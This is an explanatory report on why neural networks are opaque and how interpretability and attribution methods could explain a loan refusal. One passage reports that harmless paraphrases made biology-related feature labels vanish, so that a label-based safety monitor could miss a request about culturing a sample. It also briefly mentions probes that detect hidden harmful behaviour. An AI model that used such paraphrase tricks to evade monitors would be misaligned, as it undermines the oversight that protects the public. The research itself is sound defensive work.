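The triangle's advantage depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each is present in a share p of applicants, independently of the others. The obvious alternative gives A and B a unit each and always guesses the average, p, for C. Its average squared error is p(1 − p). The triangle's squared error is 0 when at most one feature is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

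If half of all applicants have each feature, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the other method. If one applicant in ten has each feature, the triangle's error is 0.017, compared with 0.09. At one in a hundred, its error is about 65 times smaller than the other method's. The two methods have equal error when one applicant in three has each feature.

The saving also depends on removing the negative readings. If we kept them, a single feature would cause two false readings of −0.5, whose squares sum to 0.5. With three rare features, the average error would be roughly 1.5p, and dropping C would be better. Elhage and colleagues explain that superposition is never worthwhile in a network with no nonlinear function.

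Elhage and colleagues also tested whether training alone would produce such arrangements. They generated artificial data in which each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, then trained small networks to compress the features into fewer units and recover them. One experiment used 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, and the less important ones were the first to share space. Features often came in pairs with exactly opposite arrows. Other groups of arrows formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

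These experiments show that superposition can happen in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues could check this because they had made the features themselves, but nobody has a full list of the features in a real network. Their networks also had to recover every feature, while a bank's network only has to estimate the risk of default and can discard whatever doesn't help. They call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

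Later work offers some support. The post on GPT-2 cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who found many polysemantic units in a family of language models but could still recover concepts cleanly by combining a few units. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler patterns, to extract very large numbers of candidate features.

Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and polysemantic units alone don't prove it. Suppose two units represent two features with the arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each unit responds to both features, so both units are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are as many units as features and the arrows are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Barez and colleagues also report evidence that networks represent some things in ways that no single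 direction captures, and one critic has argued that features may not always exist as separate objects inside the network.

This evidence comes from images, text and artificial data, so applying it to a credit network is more speculative still. A layer of 1,000 units could give each of 100 input variables its own unit, but not each of the 4,950 pairs of variables. If the toy results carry over, a fact that matters for every applicant, such as income, would probably get its own direction, and rare combinations would share directions. Finding out whether this happens in an actual lender's network would require examining one.

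### Which property makes a network opaque?

Even if superposition explains why single units are hard to interpret, something else might explain why a network's decisions are hard to follow. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) considers five common explanations: networks are very large, they calculate with continuous numbers, they are nonlinear, their internal parameters have no defined meaning, and they learn incrementally, from small batches of records in a particular order.

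Søgaard starts with a model that people can already follow, adds one property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network would not tell us much, because the network might stay opaque for another reason even if that property contributed. His starting models are a small decision tree and a small *Naive Bayes* classifier. In lending, a Naive Bayes classifier would record how common each answer on the form was among past borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid, then combine these figures as though the answers were unrelated.

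He asks the question separately for what this report calls prediction opacity and learning opacity (his own terms are inference-opacity and training-opacity):

| Property | Søgaard's main test case | Enough for prediction opacity? | Enough for learning opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tree or Naive Bayes model with millions of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Small Naive Bayes, which already uses probabilities | No | No |
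| Nonlinearity | A small tree, which is already nonlinear | No | No |
| Undefined parameter meaning | A small tree that uses a compound quantity | No | No |
| Incremental training | A two-parameter model trained on records in random order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

As an example of nonlinearity, Søgaard gives a decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. This is the same pattern as in the loan network, and the tree needs only two questions to express it. Functions like max(0, …) are not mysterious either. Søgaard compares them to simple tax systems, in which a different rule applies above a threshold.

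Søgaard's argument about undefined meaning relies on quantities like mass, which we can use as shorthand for volume times density. He argues that a hidden unit combining two input variables is no harder to understand than mass. If a unit combines hundreds of variables and we lose track of them, he says the problem is again size.

Size makes even simple models opaque. A Naive Bayes classifier might call a short film review positive because four approving words outweigh two critical ones. If the review is long enough, there are too many words on each side for anyone to keep in mind. But each parameter is still a simple statistic of the training records, so anyone can say where it came from. A large Naive Bayes model therefore has prediction opacity without learning opacity.

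In incremental training, the order of the records can change the final weights, as in the worked example of training, and developers often do not keep that order. Some incremental methods are guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever the order, which is why Søgaard adds the exception. He argues that training history cannot create prediction opacity, because a network's random starting weights could, by an enormous coincidence, equal those of a fully trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to read, although one had never been trained on any data.

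The loan network supports this part of Søgaard's argument. It has hidden units and a nonlinear function, and gradient descent could have trained it, but we could explain all four of its decisions. He offers the bold hypothesis that no small model has prediction opacity, and says he has found no counterexample in the literature.

Size is harder to accept as the whole explanation. The test increases size by millions but adds only small amounts of the other properties. When a critic replies that a unit mixing hundreds of variables, or a long chain of nonlinear steps, would be impossible to follow, Søgaard counts this as an effect of size. That is a reasonable way to speak, but it means that if a property makes a network hard to follow only when there is a lot of it, that property could never be identified as a cause.

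He also considers the objection that the five properties are worse in combination. He replies that many networks lack at least one of them, and that other methods combine size, undefined meaning and incremental training but are still usually considered transparent. But the second point relies on what people usually say, and he has just argued that a very large Naive Bayes model is opaque, even though he expects many researchers to say otherwise.

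I think a modified form of the objection survives, namely that two models of the same size can be opaque in quite different ways. If a Naive Bayes model and a neural network each have two million parameters, nobody can hold either in mind. But an engineer can pick any parameter in the Naive Bayes model and say what it means, perhaps how common a recent move was among defaulters. There may be no useful way to say what one weight in the network means.

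Søgaard discusses a related distinction by Zerilli, who calls a large linear model *intelligible*, because we can inspect it piece by piece, but not *fathomable*, because we can't take it all in at once. Søgaard objects that linearity is the wrong criterion. A rule that outputs "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear but easy to understand. He is right, but the distinction doesn't depend on linearity. We can call a model intelligible if its parts have meanings we can state.

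### Parts that nobody has a word for

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined two kinds of opacity that fit this difference. In his work on computer simulations, he calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to what we can learn from it. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all this. Humphreys was partly thinking of processes too fast for people to follow. Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the difficulty, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet we can examine it afterwards. Our example of the clerk supports her objection, since 24 days of slow calculation produced no explanation.

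His later work on deep networks concerns *representational opacity*. What a network represents is spread over many units, and we often lack a method for working out what the patterns refer to. Ratti (2026) sets out and criticises this work in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Alvarado and Humphreys also suggest that some representations may not correspond to any familiar concept, which raises the question of whether a few are permanently unknowable. Barez and colleagues likewise allow that a network may contain distinct, reusable concepts that people have no words to describe.

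Ratti's main reply is that this matters for some purposes and not others. In cancer research, an opaque model is little help in explaining how a tumour develops, because biologists can't match its parts to genes and processes. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's output with clinical and laboratory measurements. A bank can similarly compare risk scores with later repayments. But our borrower asked why she was refused, and the missing concepts matter for answering her.

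The idea that some representations can never be understood is much less certain. People have often had to invent words for useful quantities, so the lack of a word today is weak evidence that nobody could understand a representation. Repeated failures to interpret a pattern would not be enough to show that it is beyond human understanding.

The engineers need to know which kind of difficulty they have. A points table with 5,000 plainly labelled rows, such as "moved home this year", would have too many parts to follow, but a computer could sort the rows that applied to the borrower by their effect and print the ten largest. The list would be incomplete, but she would understand each line.

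A table might have only one row, "pattern 17: 40 points", where pattern 17 is a combination of activations taken from a network. Shortening the table can't make it easier to understand. Søgaard could fairly reply that this is no counterexample to his hypothesis, because the network behind pattern 17 is large. But making that network smaller may not be enough either. He notes that developers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of accuracy. That would still leave the bank's network with about 105,000 weights, and removing the others wouldn't label any of them.

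The engineers would have to work out what pattern 17 responds to by comparing applicants for whom it is strong with applicants for whom it is weak. They might call it "financial strain", but that would be a hypothesis. To test it, they would need to change the pattern inside the network and see whether the risk scores moved as they would expect for financial strain.

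## How much researchers can read inside a trained network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's outputs from its weights and activations. Researchers developed most of its methods on language models, which predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Applying them to lending therefore takes some guesswork, but the bank's engineers could try them on pattern 17 because they have the network, a computer and many old applications. The defendant's lawyers could not try any of them if the owner of the program that scored him keeps it secret.

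### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on another network's activations. Suppose the engineers want to know whether a hidden layer contains information about unstable income. They run several thousand old applications through the network, record the layer's activations for each, and label each applicant's income stable or unstable. Then they train the probe to predict the label from the activations. It is usually a single weighted sum:

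probability of "unstable" = g(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the probe's weights and bias, and g is a function such as the sigmoid. The probe does not change the bank's network. The engineers get an accuracy figure and a direction in activation space, w, that is associated with unstable income.

A flexible enough probe can also fit meaningless labels. Researchers therefore train a second probe on random labels, and if it does almost as well, the first probe's accuracy is no evidence about the layer.

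Even when a probe's success is genuine, it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the loan network, which copies x1 and has an output weight of 0. A probe on the hidden units could now pick out everyone who had moved home, yet deleting the new unit would not change any score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in human vision. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will classify it.

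This matters to a bank that wants to check for discrimination. A probe might recover applicants' ethnicity from the activations even if the network made no use of it. Barez and colleagues accept probes as a way to look for sensitive information, but want other tests before anyone concludes that the network relies on it. One such test removes the probe's direction from the activations:

new h = h − (h·w / w·w)·w

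If removing the information changes the risk scores, the network probably used it, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If the scores don't change, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### Changing activations

In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on one case, replace some of its activations with those from another case, and let the rest of the calculation continue. They measure the effect as the original output minus the new one.

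Our borrower, who moved and kept her job, has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 in the counting network, and a score of 1. If we replace her h1 with the 0 from the applicant who neither moved nor changed jobs, her score falls to 0 and the bank lends. The same patch has the same effect in the comparing network, even though h1 counts events in the counting network and picks out people who moved without changing jobs in the comparing one. Hu and colleagues warn against confusing evidence that a part matters with evidence of what it does.

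We can distinguish the two networks with a better patch, using h1 from the applicant who only changed jobs. That value is 1 in the counting network, so the borrower's score stays at 1, but it is 0 in the comparing network, so her score falls to 0. We could choose this patch only because we already had both explanations in mind.

Patching can also put a network into a state that no applicant would produce. If we give the borrower the h2 of the person who did both, the counting network's activations are 1 and 1, which no application can cause, and the score is −1. In larger networks, later parts may also compensate for whatever the researchers removed. Hu and colleagues cite language models in which the amount of compensation varied from input to input, so a small effect from removing a part does not show that the part was unimportant.

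By patching many units and connections, researchers can assemble a *circuit*, a subset of the network that accounts for some behaviour. Programs can automate the search by cutting connections one at a time and restoring those whose removal changes the output by more than a chosen amount. Researchers then test the circuit in two ways. The behaviour should disappear when they disable the circuit, and it should remain when they keep the circuit intact and replace the activity in the rest of the network with activity from a different case. According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are small and also pass both tests, and circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. The unexplained part could decide the case of a borrower just above the bank's threshold.

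### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the engineers have to know what they are looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that produces a list of candidate features without any labels. It takes in the activations of one layer and has to rebuild them from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero:

z = max(0, W_in·h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out·z + b_out

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the entries of z)

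The first line, the encoder, turns the activations h into z, the strengths of the candidate features. The second, the decoder, adds up one arrow per candidate to give ĥ, the reconstruction. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, and researchers choose λ, the weight on the penalty. They also fix the length of the arrows, since otherwise training could shrink z and lengthen the arrows to avoid the penalty. For a layer of 1,000 units, the bank might use 8,000 candidates, with a few dozen active for any one applicant. If the layer does store features in superposition, this is a way to separate them. The candidates still need names, as pattern 17 did, and when there are millions of them, researchers usually have a language model name them.

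The triangle of features from the previous section shows why the list may not be unique. Let A be a recent move and B a divorce. When both are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with arrows for A and B can rebuild this exactly with two strengths of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. But another autoencoder might have a single arrow pointing at (0.5, 0.87) and need only one strength of 1, at a penalty of λ. If the same people often move and divorce, training will tend to favour the single arrow. The engineers would then read "moved out after a divorce" instead of "moved" and "divorced", and the "moved" candidate would stay at zero even though the person had moved. Barez and colleagues describe the same failure in language models, where a candidate for words starting with S may be inactive on "short" because a more specific candidate is active instead.

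The penalty also distorts the strengths. When only A is present, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature that is fully present gets a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths and setting the others to zero.

Researchers can check an autoencoder by measuring its reconstruction error, or by replacing the network's activations h with the reconstruction ĥ and seeing whether the outputs stay similar. To test a single candidate feature, they can suppress it and see whether the output changes as the feature's name would suggest. The name alone is weak evidence. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites an experiment in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

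Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a new random seed, often fewer than half of the candidate features recur. Common features with a clear meaning are more stable than rare ones, and broader groups of features are more stable than single ones. So pattern 17 might be missing from the next list even if the bank never retrains its network. When researchers already know which concept they want to find, a simple probe often detects it better than an autoencoder.

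### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network gets from there to the next layer. A *transcoder* also has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes the numbers that enter a block of hidden units and has to reproduce the numbers that come out, again with few active candidates. This gives researchers a more readable substitute for one step of the calculation.

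In *circuit tracing*, researchers replace such blocks throughout a language model and trace one output backwards. This produces a graph for a single input, where the points are candidate features and the lines show how much each adds to the next. This is the closest method in this section to what our borrower wants. A graph of her case might run from her recent move, through pattern 17, to the risk score.

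However, the graph describes the substitute. Barez and colleagues report the main test of the method, by Ameisen and colleagues in 2025. When the substitutes ran on their own in an 18-layer language model, the most likely next word matched the original's for only about half of the inputs. To get an exact match on one input, the researchers added a correction for the substitutes' errors and held fixed the model's *attention*, the part that moves information between words. The correction doesn't explain why the substitutes were wrong. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each input separately partly defeats the purpose of recovering a mechanism that works in general.

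Some of these obstacles would be smaller at the bank. Training the transcoders for a language model with nine billion parameters took about 3,800 hours on a high-end processor, whereas the bank's network has only about two million weights and no attention to hold fixed. That makes circuit tracing easier to try on a credit network, though a substitute that imitates the network poorly could still give a misleading graph.

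### Reading words, and removing weights

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) translated activations into words more directly. For each word or word-piece the model can output, they calculated how a small change in the activations partway through the network would affect the model's tendency to produce it later. This gives an arrow for each word. Multiplying the current activations by the arrows, as we did to read the triangle, gives a list of words the activations favour, including words the model never writes. According to Barez and colleagues, the method has been useful on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and pushing the activations along an arrow can steer the model towards the corresponding concept.

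The method covers only part of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, its lists of word-pieces were most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers. A concept that takes several word-pieces can also be ambiguous, since "photo" might stand for photoperiodism or something else. According to a blog post by the company Apolo, a second-hand source, the readable part accounts for just a few percent of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the thoughts that people can report, as opposed to the brain activity that keeps them upright.

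The method would do little for the borrower, because it takes its vocabulary from the model's outputs. A credit network has only one output, the risk score, so the same calculation would show which activations raise the score but provide no words to describe them.

Another approach is to train the network in a way that makes it easier to read. Barez and colleagues describe how Gao and colleagues trained language models in which almost all the weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, and they kept fewer as training went on. With fewer than 1 percent of the weights left, each hidden unit received input from far fewer others, and the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller. The circuits also passed both tests, disabling the circuit and leaving only the circuit intact.

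This is probably the most encouraging result for a bank. The method needs more computing power than ordinary training and makes models somewhat less accurate at a given size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But 1 percent of our bank's network would be only about 21,000 weights, far below that range. The engineers could explain only the new network's decisions, however, not those the old one had already made.

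### What one synonym can do

The borrower would reasonably expect her explanation to stay the same if a trivial detail of her application changed. Ladner and Althoff tested something similar in five open language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used autoencoders and transcoders that other researchers had published for these models.

In each sentence they picked a word with many dictionary meanings and listed the 20 strongest candidate features at that word. They then replaced one earlier word with a synonym or, in the most severe version, had a language model rephrase the sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 that share ten features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

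They did not simply compare the lists for the two sentences. For every hidden unit, they took the range of activations across a sentence's paraphrases, which together form a box, and had a computer search the box for the point where the list differed most from the original. These are the lowest overlaps that the search found, averaged over the layers of each model:

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
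|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

An overlap of 0.37 means that roughly 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.79 means about 18. A point in the box may not correspond to any actual sentence, so an ordinary synonym may change the list less than this. The search can also miss a point that would change it more.

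In one example, a user asks Gemma 2 2B how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest candidates had labels related to biology. The box came from harmless changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody". The computer searched it and found a point where all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on the labels could have let the request through.

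Ladner and Althoff also used *formal verification*, which can prove that a statement holds at every point in the box, including points that a search would never try. They retrained an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 with a penalty on errors anywhere in the box. The largest error they could not rule out fell by about 90 percent, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay on the list throughout the box. More may stay, since a failed proof is not evidence that a feature drops off the list.

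Another reason to be cautious about blaming the autoencoder is that GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21 percent of the paraphrases with one synonym. If the model's own calculation changes, an accurate description of it should change too, and Ladner and Althoff think this is a reasonable explanation for the poor result after retraining. Their better evidence against the substitutes is that the substitutes' outputs differed substantially from what they were supposed to reproduce, and the gap generally grew in later layers.

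A bank could run the same kind of check by varying the borrower's income by a few dollars and seeing whether pattern 17 stays on her list. It might even be able to produce the proofs, since Ladner and Althoff ran theirs on a laptop in a little over a minute per sentence and layer, and GPT-2's layers are not much narrower than the bank's.

### How much understanding is enough?

Developers have been open about how little they understand their AI systems. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not know how their own systems work, and are right to be concerned. He noted that this opacity can legally block uses such as mortgage decisions, because lenders must be able to explain them.

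Researchers disagree about whether to pursue the ambitious aim of a complete and verified account of how a network works. Some take a more pragmatic approach and look for tools that help with a specific task, such as detecting a hidden behaviour, even if most of the network remains unexplained.

The history of one small problem suggests how hard the ambitious aim is. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra with exact rules. A 2023 paper proposed an explanation of what the networks had learned. In 2024 other researchers argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader explanation that included them. Careful experiments supported each explanation. Credit risk has no exact rules to check an explanation against, so a bank would find it even harder to know when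 its explanation was complete.

The pragmatic aim has had some successes. Researchers trained simple probes that could detect a language model's hidden harmful behaviour without having been shown the behaviour or its trigger. But a tool that finds one problem may miss others. If engineers examine 30 percent of a network's calculations and find no sign of discrimination, discrimination could still arise in the other 70 percent, so Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of the network they covered. They also report that current tools for looking inside networks gave no clear advantage to automated auditors, which can often learn as much by studying inputs and outputs.

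In their assessment, researchers can now extract interpretable features, find circuits for some tasks and change a model's behaviour in targeted ways. But the methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar kinds of input, and are hard to apply to the largest models. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

The pragmatic aim seems more realistic for a lender, at least when the lender has a specific question, such as whether the network uses ethnicity. The borrower's question falls somewhere between the two aims. She doesn't need to know how the network treats everybody, but a partial account of her own case could leave out what decided it.

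### What the borrower could learn today

Suppose the borrower's risk score is 0.62 and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. The engineers train transcoders on the bank's network and trace her score backwards through it. They find that pattern 17 is strong in her case and that her recent move and irregular income both contribute to it. When they suppress the pattern, her score falls to 0.47. They get much the same result when they repeat the test on other applicants, with new seeds for the transcoders, and with small changes to her income.

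The bank could then tell her that a combination of her recent move and irregular income had tipped the decision. She would understand this explanation, and it would be better supported than a guess based on which units were active. But it would still depend on the engineers' description of pattern 17 and on how closely the transcoders matched the network, and it wouldn't justify the refusal.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the experimental results above come from language models. A researcher who reads "pathogen" in a language model's activations can check that reading against the text, but the bank's engineers have only columns of numbers to check "financial strain" against.

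If the borrower only wants to know whether her move mattered, the engineers can find out without examining pattern 17. They can change the answer about the move on her application, run the network again and compare the two scores.

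## Explanations computed without opening the network

If we change either answer on our borrower's application, the loan network's score falls from 1 to 0 and the bank lends. Both answers therefore made a difference to the decision, and we can find this out without looking at the network's weights.

A real application might have 100 answers, and nobody could try every combination of changes, so researchers have developed methods for choosing which changes to try and summarising the results. An *input attribution* divides the credit for one output among the input variables. A *counterfactual explanation* describes changes to the input that would have changed the decision. Most of these methods need only a way to submit altered applications and see the scores, so they work on decision trees and secret formulas as well as on neural networks.

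### A simple model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an attribution method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It relies on the idea that a network too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply near one applicant, just as a curve looks straight from close up. A computer makes many altered copies of the application and runs them through the network. It then fits a simple model, the *surrogate*, to the scores, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few input variables, and its weights are the explanation. LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

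Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's score for the altered copy z, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated surrogates.

The loan network has only four possible applications, so we can do this by hand. Suppose a copy with one changed answer counts half as much as the original, and a copy with two changed answers counts a quarter. The best weighted sum then gives 1/3 to the borrower's move, 1/3 to the fact that she kept her job, and 1/9 to everybody as a constant. These add up to 0.78, although her real score is 1. Other weights for the copies lead to other explanations:

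| Weight of a copy with one changed answer | Credit for her move | Credit for keeping her job | Surrogate's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

In the top row, where all four applications count equally, the surrogate is the same useless sum that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated for this pattern. In the bottom row, the surrogate is nearly right about her only because it almost ignores everyone else. The engineers can't determine from the facts of her case which row to use.

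Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not be faithful if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. That would be a useful warning here, because in the middle row the surrogate gives 0.11 to an applicant who only changed jobs, while the network gives 1.

### Sharing out the score

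The best-known alternative is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input variables, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

Let v(S) be the average score we would expect if we knew only the applicant's answers for a set S of input variables. If there are M variables in all, the credit for variable i is

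φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Imagine that we learn the applicant's answers one at a time and note how much each answer changes the expected score. The formula averages that change over every possible order of learning them.

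Suppose the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common. Before we know anything about the borrower, her expected score is 0.5. If we learn that she moved, it stays at 0.5, because half of the people who moved score 1 and half score 0. If we learn that she kept her job instead, it also stays at 0.5. Once we know both facts, it is 1. The fact we learn second therefore gets all of the remaining 0.5, and the fact we learn first gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each fact gets +0.25:

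0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1

A bank might report this as "your move added 0.25 to your risk score, and so did keeping your job". But neither fact raises the average risk on its own; only the combination matters. For an applicant who moved and also changed jobs, the same calculation gives the move −0.25. The figures would also be bad advice for the borrower. If she reversed both facts, she would have changed jobs and not moved, and the bank refuses those applicants too.

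Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the score, a missing variable must get no credit, and a variable's credit must not fall when a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same. They also show that LIME produces the same values with one particular choice of weights. The result is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an arbitrary division, but it does not show that an interaction can be divided in a way that helps the borrower. A rectangle's area, for example, depends on its width and height together, so we cannot say how much of it comes from the width.

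The counting network's scores for the four applicants match the comparing network's, so the two networks also have the same SHAP values. An explanation computed from these scores can't show that the networks' hidden units do different things. Barez and colleagues likewise say that attribution in general can show which inputs matter but not how the network processes them.

### Which applicant to compare her with

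SHAP needs a *baseline*, the applicants whose answers stand in for those we are pretending not to know. The choice can change the explanation completely:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Credit for her move | Credit for keeping her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who did neither | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Someone who did both | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Someone who only changed jobs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four kinds equally | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

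Each of the four rows is a correct answer to a different question. The top row explains why her score differs from that of someone with no disruptions, which most people would probably want to know. An applicant who sees only the credits can't tell which question the bank has answered.

Real applicants are not spread evenly across these cases, so even with a fixed population, the scores can depend on how we fill in unknown answers. Suppose 80 percent neither moved nor changed jobs, 10 percent only moved, 5 percent only changed jobs and 5 percent did both. If we fill in unknown answers from the whole population, her move gets 0.80 and keeping her job gets 0.05. If we use only people who share her known answers, the figures are 0.70 and 0.15. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the second way, but many programs use the first as an approximation that assumes the variables are independent.

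Ordinary data preparation has a similar effect. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict from United States census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. He then kept the forest fixed and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age groups. With three groups of equal width, every age under about 41 became 29.2. He tried six groupings on the same 120 people and repeated every explanation with new random seeds to measure how much the explanations varied from the seed alone.

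The credit SHAP gave to age changed by more than this random variation in all six groupings, while the credit LIME gave it did so in only two. This comparison overstates LIME's advantage, because its explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, which makes a real change harder to detect. Depending on the grouping, SHAP's credit for age changed substantially for 45 to 94 percent of people while their predicted class stayed the same. However, the ranking of the variables hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same.

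Patel points out that, for SHAP, grouping the ages amounts to explaining a slightly different person against a slightly different baseline. An accurate method should therefore produce some of the change. His results come from census data and a forest model, but they suggest that a lender can rely more on the order of the reasons than on their exact sizes.

### When LIME and SHAP disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, 86 percent of the responses about how to settle such conflicts were either rules of thumb, such as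 using a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

In a recent study of credit data, SHAP and LIME only partly agreed on which variables mattered most. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used 32,581 public loan records to train a combination of four tree-based models and a neural network. They ranked 17 variables by average importance, using SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The two top-ten lists shared eight variables, but the top-three lists shared only one. Owning a home ranked first with LIME and eleventh with SHAP. The correlation between the two orderings of the eight shared variables was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. With so few variables, a correlation that weak could be due to chance.

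These are averages over different numbers of applicants, so some of the disagreement may come from the samples. The averages also don't show how often the methods disagree about one person. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports a similar result for German Credit, a widely used public data set, where LIME shared six of its top ten variables with the SHAP methods.

Which method is more stable depends on the measure. In the same 2025 comparison, LIME was the most stable method on German Credit. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) used a different index and found LIME less stable than SHAP overall. LIME's scores on German Credit ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the kind of tree-based model it was explaining.

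Pratama and Tseng also checked whether each variable pushed the risk in the same direction for different applicants. Income pushed it in the more common direction for only 53 percent of applicants, which Pratama and Tseng compare to a coin flip. Attributions can vary like this and still be correct. In the loan network, a recent move correctly gets +0.25 for half of the people who moved and −0.25 for the other half. Pratama and Tseng allow that some of the variation in their data is also legitimate, since a high income can mean something different alongside a very large loan. A bank can't safely turn one applicant's attribution into a general rule, even if the attribution is correct.

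A more serious problem for applicants is that a model can use a fact that its explanation omits. In these loan records, an earlier default ranked sixteenth of the 17 variables, although it was among the strongest in a logistic regression on the same data. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the lender's own loan grade, another input variable, which already takes past defaults into account. If a lender used these attributions to write the notice it must send a rejected applicant, the notice could describe the model accurately and still omit the default that led to the poor grade.

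*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but methods can agree and still mislead. On the loan network, LIME and SHAP both attribute the refusal equally to the two inputs, yet a borrower who changed both would still be refused.

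### Scrambled weights and disguised models

If somebody scrambles a network's weights, any explanation of what the network has learned ought to change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this into a test for *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, in one layer or in all of them, and compare the maps before and after. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two methods of making these maps, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's weights. Such a map can't show what the network learned, though it may look convincing.

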